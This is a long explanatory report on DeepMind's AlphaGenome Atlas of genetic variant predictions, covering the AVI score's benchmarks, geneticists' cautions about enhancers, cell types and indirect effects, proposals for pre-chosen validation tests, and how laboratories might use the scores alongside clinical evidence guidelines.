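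Most clinical laboratories follow guidelines, published by two American professional bodies in 2015, that treat a high population frequency as evidence that a variant is benign. If many of ClinVar's benign variants are common, a model can partly separate them from pathogenic ones by telling common variants from rare ones. DeepMind trained AVI to do this but GPN-Star had no such training, so the comparison would favour AVI. Comparing pathogenic variants only with equally rare benign ones would remove much of the advantage.

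The guidelines also count a synonymous variant's lack of predicted effect on splicing as evidence that it is benign, provided the DNA letter is not highly conserved. AVI has inputs for both splicing and conservation, so its lead over CADD on synonymous variants, 0.57 to 0.35, may partly reflect agreement with the laboratories' method. However, recent versions of CADD also include splicing predictions and conservation.

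AVI's design makes circularity unlikely to explain all of the lead of 0.76 to 0.44. DeepMind did not train AVI on ClinVar's classifications, and its network, which has about 2,000 adjustable numbers and does not take frequency as an input, can hardly memorise individual variants.

Cheng and colleagues' laboratory comparisons are a better answer, because whether cells survive in an editing screen doesn't depend on what experts believed about a variant. But those screens mostly test coding DNA and nearby splice sites. For non-coding variants further from a gene's coding parts, the evidence for AVI depends more on ClinVar and on statistical links like those in UK Biobank.

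## The cautions geneticists and developers voiced

On 23 September 2026, fifteen days after the launch, the science news site Live Science published RJ Mackenzie's article on the Atlas, *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, whose headline continues "but experts warn to take its predictions with caution". Geneticists and DeepMind itself had been giving specific warnings since launch week.

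### A "new era" and a warning

Mackenzie describes the Atlas as a freely available database of predicted effects, with a simple score for each variant. The description is accurate, except that the Atlas is free only for non-commercial users.

Mackenzie goes too far in writing that AlphaGenome, the underlying model, predicts how changes to DNA alter "proteins, cells and, ultimately, the human experience". The model predicts only molecular measurements, such as the amount of RNA. Žiga Avsec of DeepMind had told Scientific American in January that predicting how a disease develops from the genome was "an extremely hard problem", and that the model could not "magically predict that".

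Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind had also talked to the BBC that month about a "new era", but he meant AI in science generally. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google researchers say their new AI tool AlphaGenome can help decode* repeats the remark.

Greg Findlay, who runs a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute, told Live Science that the Atlas "looks like a great resource". Findlay led the 2018 screen of *BRCA1* variants, which measured in cells the kind of effect that the AVI score is meant to rank. Live Science writes that Findlay "isn't involved with AlphaGenome Atlas", but Google DeepMind's launch post thanks a Greg Findlay among the people who gave technical support and feedback. Both can be true if "involved" means building the Atlas or writing its paper.

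Live Science's subheading adds that the predictions "aren't always accurate". For a user, the type of variant matters more than the overall accuracy.

### Splice sites, promoters and enhancers

On launch day, Avsec told reporters that AlphaGenome works well for some classes of variant, such as those that affect splicing or promoters. According to Kahn, he said it can miss others, particularly in enhancers. The risk is that the model predicts no effect on a gene's activity when there is one.

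The difference has biological reasons. Nearly every stretch that cells cut out of RNA starts with the letters GT in the DNA and ends with AG, and the genome has some 200,000 such stretches to learn from. A promoter has a looser pattern, but it sits next to its gene, so the model seldom has to work out which gene it controls. With an enhancer, the model has to account for several things at once: transcription factors tolerate many sequence changes in the patterns they bind, the gene may be far away with other genes in between, and a second enhancer may make up for the loss of the first.

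The evidence supports Avsec's warning. DeepMind had said in June 2025 that control regions more than 100,000 letters from their gene remained a challenge. Murphy, Koo and a colleague called for rigorous tests on these distant regions. The July 2026 calibration preprint found that the model's predictions clustered far too closely together at distant enhancers.

But AlphaGenome does catch some enhancer variants. Avsec and colleagues tested it on three groups of mutations that cause leukaemia by switching on *TAL1*. For one mutation, which replaces a C with ACG, the model correctly predicted the whole chain of events. It predicted more of two chemical marks found on enhancers at the site of the mutation, where experiments had found a new enhancer. It also predicted less of two marks associated with silenced genes near the start of *TAL1*, and more RNA and more of a mark associated with active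 transcription along the gene.

This was a favourable case because the new enhancer is only 7,500 letters from the gene and researchers already knew what the mutations did. Creating a new enhancer is also a larger change than slightly weakening an existing one.

Users therefore need to know where a variant is to interpret its score. A low splicing score at a splice site is fairly good evidence that the variant does not affect splicing, but a low gene activity score in a distant enhancer is weak evidence that the variant does not affect gene activity.

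### How a low score can clear the wrong variant

Suppose a child has a heart defect, and two variants are still under suspicion. The first is in a promoter and lowers its gene's activity in heart cells by 25%. The second is in an enhancer 200,000 letters from a different gene, whose activity it lowers by 40%. The second variant is the cause of the defect. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

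AlphaGenome predicts the promoter variant's effect exactly. It correctly predicts a drop for the enhancer variant, but puts it at 8%, a fifth of its actual size. A laboratory that follows up only predicted changes of 20% or more will keep the promoter variant and discard the enhancer variant, which is the real cause.

The next experiment could make things worse by confirming the prediction for a variant that has nothing to do with the child's heart. This would happen if the laboratory edited the promoter variant into heart cells and measured a drop of 25%.

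The size of the risk depends on how many harmful variants the model catches. Say that it flags 90% of disruptive promoter variants but only 30% of disruptive variants in distant enhancers, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless variants in both places. A low score then multiplies the odds that a variant is disruptive by

(share of disruptive variants missed) ÷ (share of harmless variants correctly passed).

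For the promoter that is 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1, and for the enhancer it is 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.7.

| | Promoter variant | Distant enhancer variant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is disruptive, before the prediction | 10% | 10% |
| Disruptive variants that the model misses | 10% | 70% |
| Chance that it is disruptive, after a low score | 1.1% | 7.3% |

The low score nearly clears the promoter variant, but the enhancer variant is almost as suspicious as before.

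The AVI score might keep the enhancer variant from being overlooked, because it also uses conservation and the predicted effect on chromatin at the variant itself. The score would help less if the enhancer had changed a lot during evolution, as many have.

A researcher can also compare the variant with its neighbours. An enhancer of 300 letters has 900 possible single-letter changes, and the Atlas has predictions for all of them. If the variant's predicted drop of 8% is the largest of the 900, the model's predictions mark that letter as important, even though 8% looks small. This comparison works only if the model ranks variants within an enhancer well, and the July preprint found that it often did not. So if the gene fits the child's symptoms, the laboratory should keep the variant on its list whatever the score.

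Single-letter changes in enhancers very far from the genes they control can cause disease. The enhancer that switches on the gene *SHH* in the developing limb is nearly a million letters from it, and changing one letter of that enhancer can give people extra fingers or toes. DeepMind's example code centres AlphaGenome's million-letter input on the variant, which leaves about 500,000 letters on each side. That input doesn't reach *SHH*, and a user could easily take the gene's absence from the results to mean that the variant doesn't affect it.

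### Gaps in the training data

DeepMind acknowledges gaps in the model's training data in its paper on the Atlas, according to Kahn. AlphaGenome can predict measurements only for cell types in which someone has already made them. A user who finds no effect in the available cell types may wrongly conclude that there is none in the cell type that matters.

This problem arose in the *TAL1* test. Avsec and colleagues had no data from the cell in which the leukaemia begins, so they used the closest available match, a type of early blood cell. They could tell that the substitute worked because they knew what they were looking for. A researcher with an unexplained variant could not check a result this way.

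Even when a tissue is in the training data, effects in a rare cell type within it may be hard to detect. Suppose one cell type produces 5% of a gene's RNA in a sample of brain tissue, and a variant silences the gene only in those cells. The gene's total RNA in the sample falls by 5%. A model trained on the whole sample could predict that drop perfectly without showing that the gene had been completely silenced in one cell type.

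DeepMind's later work supports this caution. In the paper on AlphaGenome 2, Gayoso and colleagues write that deep-learning models "poorly distinguish related cell states", such as a resting and an activated immune cell. They trained the new model partly on measurements from single cells, then tested whether it could find variants known to change a gene's activity in particular cell types. When each model's list was cut off at the point where 90% of its picks were correct, AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many of these variants as the earlier models, which means the earlier models missed at least half. Those earlier models included a version of the first AlphaGenome with extra training for the task, whereas the Atlas's predictions were made without that training.

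Rare variants are another gap. Xianghua Li of King's College London said in January that predicting their effects was still a tough challenge because "we still do not have enough good data for these cases". GTEx, the main source of measurements from human tissue, has fewer than 1,000 donors. A variant carried on one chromosome in 1,000 would turn up about twice among them, too rarely to measure its effect reliably. The model's test results on GTEx therefore come mostly from common variants, but patients with rare diseases usually have rare ones. Experiments in edited cells avoid this problem because researchers can create variants that no donor has.

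Before trusting a low score, a user should check whether the Atlas has predictions for the tissue where the disease starts. If it doesn't, the user can look at the most similar tissue but should treat the score for the disease tissue as missing, not zero.

### Effects that pass through other genes

Kahn also reports that the paper acknowledges a limited ability to capture indirect effects, which occur when a variant affects one gene and so changes the level of a regulatory protein that may control many other genes.

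A good example is *BCL11A*, whose protein keeps the genes for fetal haemoglobin switched off after birth. In Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease that British regulators approved in 2023, doctors take a patient's blood stem cells and cut an enhancer of *BCL11A*. The developing red blood cells then make less of the protein, so the fetal genes switch back on and the patient has working haemoglobin again.

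At best, AlphaGenome could predict that a variant in that enhancer would reduce *BCL11A* expression, the first step in the variant's effect. The enhancer and *BCL11A* are on chromosome 2, but the fetal haemoglobin genes are on chromosome 11, outside the DNA that the model takes in. AlphaGenome also has no input for the amount of BCL11A protein in a cell. The Atlas entry for such a variant would therefore omit the change in fetal haemoglobin, the effect that matters most to the patient.

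This limit follows from how the model works, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Researchers should not treat the genes in an Atlas entry as a full list of those the variant affects. If one of them encodes a transcription factor, they should find out what that protein controls. The surest way is to edit the variant into suitable cells and measure RNA from every gene, including those on other chromosomes.

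### One change at a time

According to Wen, Avsec also warned at the launch that the Atlas can't directly capture what several variants do together, because it changes one letter of the reference genome at a time. Avsec added that researchers can use statistical methods to try to account for this.

Predicting the effects of two variants separately can give a badly wrong result, as the codon GAG shows. Changing its first letter to T gives the stop codon TAG, and changing its middle letter to C gives GCG, which codes for alanine. But a person with both changes on the same copy of the chromosome has TCG, which codes for serine, so the protein is full length with one amino acid changed. A researcher who looked up the two variants separately would wrongly expect the stop codon to cut the protein short.

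Conversely, two variants may each weaken an enhancer slightly and together push the gene's activity below what the body needs. In many inherited diseases, a patient becomes ill only because both copies of a gene are faulty, each with a different variant. The Atlas can score the two variants, but the user has to notice that they affect the same gene.

Researchers can account for nearby variants fairly simply. They can check whether the patient has others close by on the same copy of the chromosome, include them all in the sequence and run AlphaGenome on the result. Doing this for a person's entire genome is much riskier. DeepMind said in June 2025 that it had not designed or validated the model for predictions from personal genomes, a known weakness of such models.

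### What Kircher and Lehner said

Martin Kircher, a bioinformatician at the Max Delbrück Center in Berlin, helped develop the older CADD score and led the 2019 experiments behind the July calibration preprint. According to Wen, Kircher called the Atlas a practical and generous way to give more people access to a powerful model. But he said it could not replace experiments or attention to the details of a case when doctors diagnose disease.

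Suppose, for example, that one faulty copy of a gene always causes a severe disorder, and a child with the disorder has a variant in that gene with a very high score. If the child's healthy father carries the same variant throughout his body, it can't be the cause. The score doesn't reflect this because the Atlas has no information about the father. A researcher should therefore check the parents' DNA, and whether the gene fits the symptoms, before paying for a laboratory test.

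Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, which had tested AlphaGenome with its own experiments, told reporters that the Atlas would be very useful but not revolutionary, and that this was not an AlphaFold moment. According to Wen, Lehner said that genome models like AlphaGenome were far from excellent at prediction and that nobody should yet base clinical decisions on them alone.

Lehner's comparison gives biologists a reason not to trust the Atlas just because they trust AlphaFold. Many have come to rely on AlphaFold's structures, and the Atlas comes from the same company in a similar format. But AlphaFold learned from a public archive that structural biologists had filled over half a century, with each structure in much the same form. Measurements of variants' effects come from many methods and cell types, and are hard to combine. Lehner wants the field to focus on producing more experimental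 data so that genome models can become as good as AlphaFold.

Google DeepMind calls the Atlas "a baseline rather than an endpoint" and expects the maps to become more precise as its models improve. Lehner emphasizes the data instead. AlphaGenome 2 offers some support for both views, since it has a new design and was trained on a large amount of new single-cell data.

### Tests chosen in advance

The day after the launch, the site Switzerland Omics published the most detailed request for better evidence. Its author was impressed by the experiments in DeepMind's paper but wanted to know whether the model would do as well across the rest of the genome. He or she therefore called for a larger test on "variants of uncertain significance", the label clinical laboratories use when they can't tell whether a variant is harmful.

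In the proposed test, researchers would choose the variants before doing any experiments and cover several of the ways a variant can act. They would put each variant into suitable cells, organoids (small lab-grown versions of organs) or, where justified, living animals. They would also decide beforehand what to compare, measuring splicing for a variant predicted to affect splicing and a gene's RNA for one predicted to affect that gene's activity. The prediction would have to match the result in direction, size and cell type.

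Fixing these choices in advance guards against counting the successful predictions and overlooking the failed ones, which is hard to rule out when a launch features one solved case out of several. It also guards against explaining away a failure afterwards, for example by deciding that the cells were the wrong type. Asking for the size of the effect also matters, because AlphaGenome did much worse on size than on direction when its developers tested it on GTEx.

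The proposal doesn't specify how many variants should have low scores, but a test for false all-clears would need many. If researchers made 300 low-scoring changes and none had an effect, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variants do. (If the true figure were 1%, the chance of seeing no effect in 300 changes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) Doing this separately for splice sites, promoters, nearby enhancers and distant enhancers would take 1,200 changes. That is less than a third of the number in Findlay's *BRCA1* screen, but the work would be harder because the changes would span many genes and cell types.

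Even with a perfect result, there could be many mistakes, since 1% of several billion low-scoring variants is tens of millions. But users would know how much more to trust a low score in a promoter than in a distant enhancer, which they now have to guess.

Switzerland Omics admits that this would be demanding for a typical computational laboratory, but thinks it is reasonable to ask of DeepMind, the Broad Institute and their partners. A smaller laboratory can still record the Atlas's predictions for all its candidates, including a few with low scores, before it edits any cells.

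## What researchers expected to use the Atlas for

The scientists who commented on the Atlas in September 2026 mostly expected it to save work before an experiment. Jonathan Sebat wanted to stop running the model himself, Gareth Hawkes wanted shorter lists of variants, and Ewan Birney wanted the AVI score added to software geneticists already use. None of them suggested it could replace experiments or settle a diagnosis.

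### Looking up instead of computing

Sebat, the only outside expert of the three, told Scientific American that the Atlas could streamline his laboratory's work "because we don't actually have to compute anything". "We literally can just look up everything," he said.

*Targeted antisense oligonucleotide mediated exon skipping therapies for a recurrent CEP290 mutation* shows what the computing involves. The researchers studied a T-to-G change eight letters before a coding piece of the gene *CEP290*. They ran a Python program that got predictions from AlphaGenome's API for the original and changed sequences, each with a million letters of context. They selected 17 kidney tissues and cell types, plus a few entries for the cerebellum and the eye, and averaged the kidney predictions.

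With the Atlas, the researchers could have typed the variant into a search box, but they would still have had to decide which tissues mattered. They would probably also have had to run the model to draw the plots in their paper, because the Atlas stores scores, not whole tracks.

For one variant, the Atlas saves an hour or two of programming, and it saves more time on longer lists. Each child has about 70 new mutations, so a study of 10,000 children would have about 700,000 variants to score. At one per second, a single high-end chip would take eight days to score them, and 46 days to score the roughly 4 million variants in one person's genome. An ordinary computer can match either list against the downloadable table of AVI scores in far less than a day.

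The downloadable files don't cover everything, so a researcher who wants to know what a variant does in a particular tissue has to use the website or the API. Google DeepMind describes the website as a place to "spot-check individual variants".

### What earlier lookup tools already did

Geneticists were looking up precomputed scores long before the Atlas. For *Truncating variants reveal functional divergence of the SAMD9 and SAMD9L paralogues*, a laboratory study of two related genes, the researchers collected CADD scores, took AlphaMissense scores from a website, looked up REVEL scores in a genome-wide file and got the variants' frequencies from gnomAD.

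Many laboratories avoid even that search by using dbNSFP, which combines scores from dozens of tools in one table. Ensembl, the genome database run by Birney's institute, has instructions for adding dbNSFP columns to a list of variants with a single command.

| Resource | Single-letter variants scored in advance | What a lookup returns |
|---|---|---|
| CADD | All | One score for how harmful the variant is likely to be |
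| dbNSFP | Those that alter a protein or a splice site | Scores from many tools, and conservation |
| SpliceAI | Those within genes | Predicted gain or loss of splice sites |
| AlphaMissense | Missense variants | A score from 0 to 1, and a class |
| AlphaGenome Atlas | All | The AVI score, its breakdown and about 27,000 molecular predictions |

The Atlas adds detailed predictions about gene regulation for variants that are rare or that nobody has ever seen. DeepMind had published precomputed predictions from Enformer, its 2021 model of gene activity, but only for variants fairly common in the population. A child with an unexplained disease is more likely to have a variant that the Enformer predictions didn't cover.

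The breakdown of the AVI score can also help a laboratory decide what to measure. It pointed the *DNM1* researchers to splicing, whereas a high CADD score would have shown only that the variant deserved attention.

Precomputed scores go out of date. Ensembl warns that dbNSFP's scores are specific to one version of the Ensembl gene catalogue, and that the protein sequence may differ in a newer version. The AVI score has the same weakness, since some of its inputs depend on where a protein starts and stops.

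### Choosing which variants to test first

DeepMind's Žiga Avsec told Scientific American that the AVI score is "a great starting point" for someone who doesn't know which cell types or molecular processes a disease involves. Hawkes, a collaborator, made a similar case for narrowing the search. Both have a stake in the Atlas, but the problem they describe is real and expensive.

*Computational and experimental strategies for functional validation of non-coding variants* (Jenkac, Herlihy and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on pancreatic cancer, describes how Zhong and colleagues narrowed down non-coding mutations from tumours. They started with 3,614 mutations in 314 control regions that had more mutations than expected. In reporter experiments, 178 mutations changed the reporter's activity. These were 19.45% of those tested, which implies that the group tested about 915. The group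 then used maps of how the DNA folds to identify 416 genes that the regions might control. After further experiments, they had linked one region to one gene, *ZFP36L2*.

The Atlas could help at two points in a project like this, by ranking the mutations before the reporter experiments and by suggesting which gene each one affects. A smaller laboratory that can afford only 100 tests, and picks at random from mutations like Zhong's, can expect about 19 to have an effect. A ranking that doubled the success rate would raise that to about 39. Nobody has shown that the Atlas can double the rate for enhancers, and the July calibration preprint gives reason to expect a smaller improvement.

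Hawkes's filter for statistical tests can also shorten the list of variants to test in the laboratory. One researcher could reasonably edit the four *PLA2G7* variants that passed the filter into cells, while editing all 526 one at a time would be a major project. But a filter that keeps only the top 1% will discard any variant whose effect AlphaGenome badly underestimates.

A laboratory that knows which tissue matters should probably start with the predictions for that tissue, because the AVI score leaves out the cell type. Researchers already use AlphaGenome this way. *The shared genetic architecture of the TDP‐43 spectrum*, a study of dementia genetics, used it to predict the effects of variants in the gene *TMEM106B* and selected the relevant predictions with keywords such as "microglia", "neuron" and "hippocampus".

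Others use AlphaGenome alongside other models. *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* covers 103 variants from genes for inherited retinal disease, all deep inside introns, the stretches that splicing removes. The researchers flagged an unclassified variant as a strong candidate only if SpliceAI, Pangolin and AlphaGenome all scored it above a threshold. This guards against errors peculiar to one model, but it misses variants that only one of them detects. The three models also learned from many of the same splice sites, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

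### Adding the AVI score to Ensembl's tool

Kahn reported that Birney plans to build the AVI score into his institute's Variant Effect Predictor (VEP). Birney is somewhere between an outsider and a collaborator, because the institute is DeepMind's partner on the AlphaFold Database.

A researcher gives VEP a list of variants, and the program identifies which genes and proteins each one affects. According to Ensembl, it also reports how common the variants are and which traits or diseases earlier research has linked to them. Optional plugins add further columns to the results table. Bioinformaticians can already add AVI scores to the table by downloading them and matching them to the list. An official plugin would save each laboratory that work and show the scores to people who had never thought to look for them.

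VEP set a precedent by adding AlphaMissense when DeepMind released that model's predictions in 2023, according to EMBL's *New predictions of genetic variant pathogenicity using AlphaFold protein structures*. Ensembl's *vep plugins* page says the AlphaMissense plugin adds a score and a class for each missense variant. The class is "likely benign" for scores below 0.34, "likely pathogenic" for scores above 0.564, and "ambiguous" in between.

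The AVI score will be harder to present because it has no equivalent classes. A user who sees 0.9 under AlphaMissense and 20 under AVI in the same row will need a reminder that only the AlphaMissense score is meant as a probability.

By early December there was no sign that the plugin had come out.

### A prediction's place in a diagnosis

DeepMind says AlphaGenome is not validated or approved for clinical use, but its paper allows predictions to form part of the evidence for a diagnosis. These positions are compatible if the prediction leads a researcher to a variant and other evidence supplies most of the proof, as happened with *DNM1*.

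The 2015 guidelines that most clinical laboratories follow also give computer predictions little weight. They grade evidence of harm as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and a computer prediction counts only as supporting, the weakest grade. Laboratories may count computer predictions only once, however many programs agree. The AVI score already includes AlphaMissense and conservation, so a laboratory that counted all three separately would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

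In 2018 Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the grades fit a simple formula. Supporting evidence is worth one point, moderate two, strong four and very strong eight, and each point multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic by about 2.08:

odds after = odds before × 2.08ⁿ

where *n* is the number of points. They started from a probability of 10%. Six points bring it to 90%, the level for "likely pathogenic", and ten bring it above 99%, the level for "pathogenic".

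Here is how that might work for an invented patient, a child with a severe epilepsy:

| Evidence, added in order | Grade | Total points | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 10% |
| A program predicts that the variant disrupts splicing | Supporting | 1 | 19% |
| The variant is absent from population databases | Supporting | 2 | 32% |
| Tests confirm that neither parent carries it | Strong | 6 | 90% |

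The prediction is weak evidence on its own, but without it the total would be five points, or 81%, and the variant would remain of uncertain significance. A prediction's accuracy therefore matters when other evidence has nearly settled a case, because the prediction can change the classification.

Like the parents' DNA, a well-validated laboratory test can provide strong evidence. Laboratories also look at whether the variant is inherited along with the disease in a family and whether other patients have the variant.

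Predictions can sometimes count for more than one point. Since 2022, experts have calibrated several tools for missense variants by checking what share of the variants at each score turn out to be pathogenic, and the highest scores from the best tools can now count as moderate or strong evidence. The AVI score would need the same calibration before a clinic could give it that much weight. It would probably need a separate calibration for each type of variant, since the same score is unlikely to mean the same thing at a splice site and in a distant enhancer. For enhancers, there may be too few variants already known to be pathogenic or benign.

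The gene also has to fit the patient's symptoms, according to *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a review of software for interpreting patients' DNA.

*A genetic profile of hereditary neuropathies in two Southern African cohorts* describes a sensible way to use an AI ranking. The researchers ranked their patients' variants with a commercial AI program but used the ranking only as a guide. In every case, two analysts independently reviewed the variants in the genes that fitted the patient's symptoms, so a low rank alone could not rule out the variant responsible. A laboratory could do the same with AVI, although checking the non-coding variants by hand would take much longer.

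### Uptake by December

By early December, three months after the launch, there was plenty of interest in the Atlas but little published work that used it, and no journal paper by an outside group appears to have relied on it. The *CEP290* and dementia studies ran the AlphaGenome model instead, and may have done so before the Atlas existed. The 17 November review by Jenkac and colleagues lists 14 commonly used tools for annotating variants, including CADD and VEP but not the Atlas. This is unsurprising, because a paper published in November may have been written before September.

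Some of the interest came from patients. When members of Science for ME, a forum about the illness ME/CFS, discussed Google DeepMind's announcement, one proposed looking up all the variants from DecodeME, a large genetic study of the disease. Another pointed out that many diseases involve several variants acting together. Looking up the variants is reasonable, since studies like DecodeME usually find groups of neighbouring variants that people inherit together, and predictions might help identify which one matters. But the AVI score is a poor choice for this, because DeepMind trained it to treat common variants as neutral and DecodeME mostly found common ones. The separate predictions for gene activity and splicing would be more useful.

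FEBS Network's *How AI is mapping the impact of every possible single-letter change*, a post for European biochemists, asked readers who had tried the Atlas what they found useful and where it fell short. Google was still introducing the Atlas to general readers on 17 November, when its company blog published *How genome mapping can help researchers better understand disease* (Lanquist, 2026), an interview with a DeepMind scientist. Neither post is evidence that researchers were using the Atlas.

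It is also unclear whether companies could yet license the Atlas through Google Cloud, an option DeepMind had promised "soon". By 12 November, non-commercial researchers could use the successor model, AlphaGenome 2, through the API, while commercial research was limited to a small preview, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026).

The new model, AlphaGenome 2, may change how people use the Atlas before many have published anything with it. Gayoso and colleagues designed the model so that users can specify a cell type or state, but its precomputed scores cover fewer than one in a thousand of the variants in the Atlas. A university laboratory with a long list of variants could use the Atlas to narrow the list to a few dozen, then run AlphaGenome 2 on those in the cells it studies.
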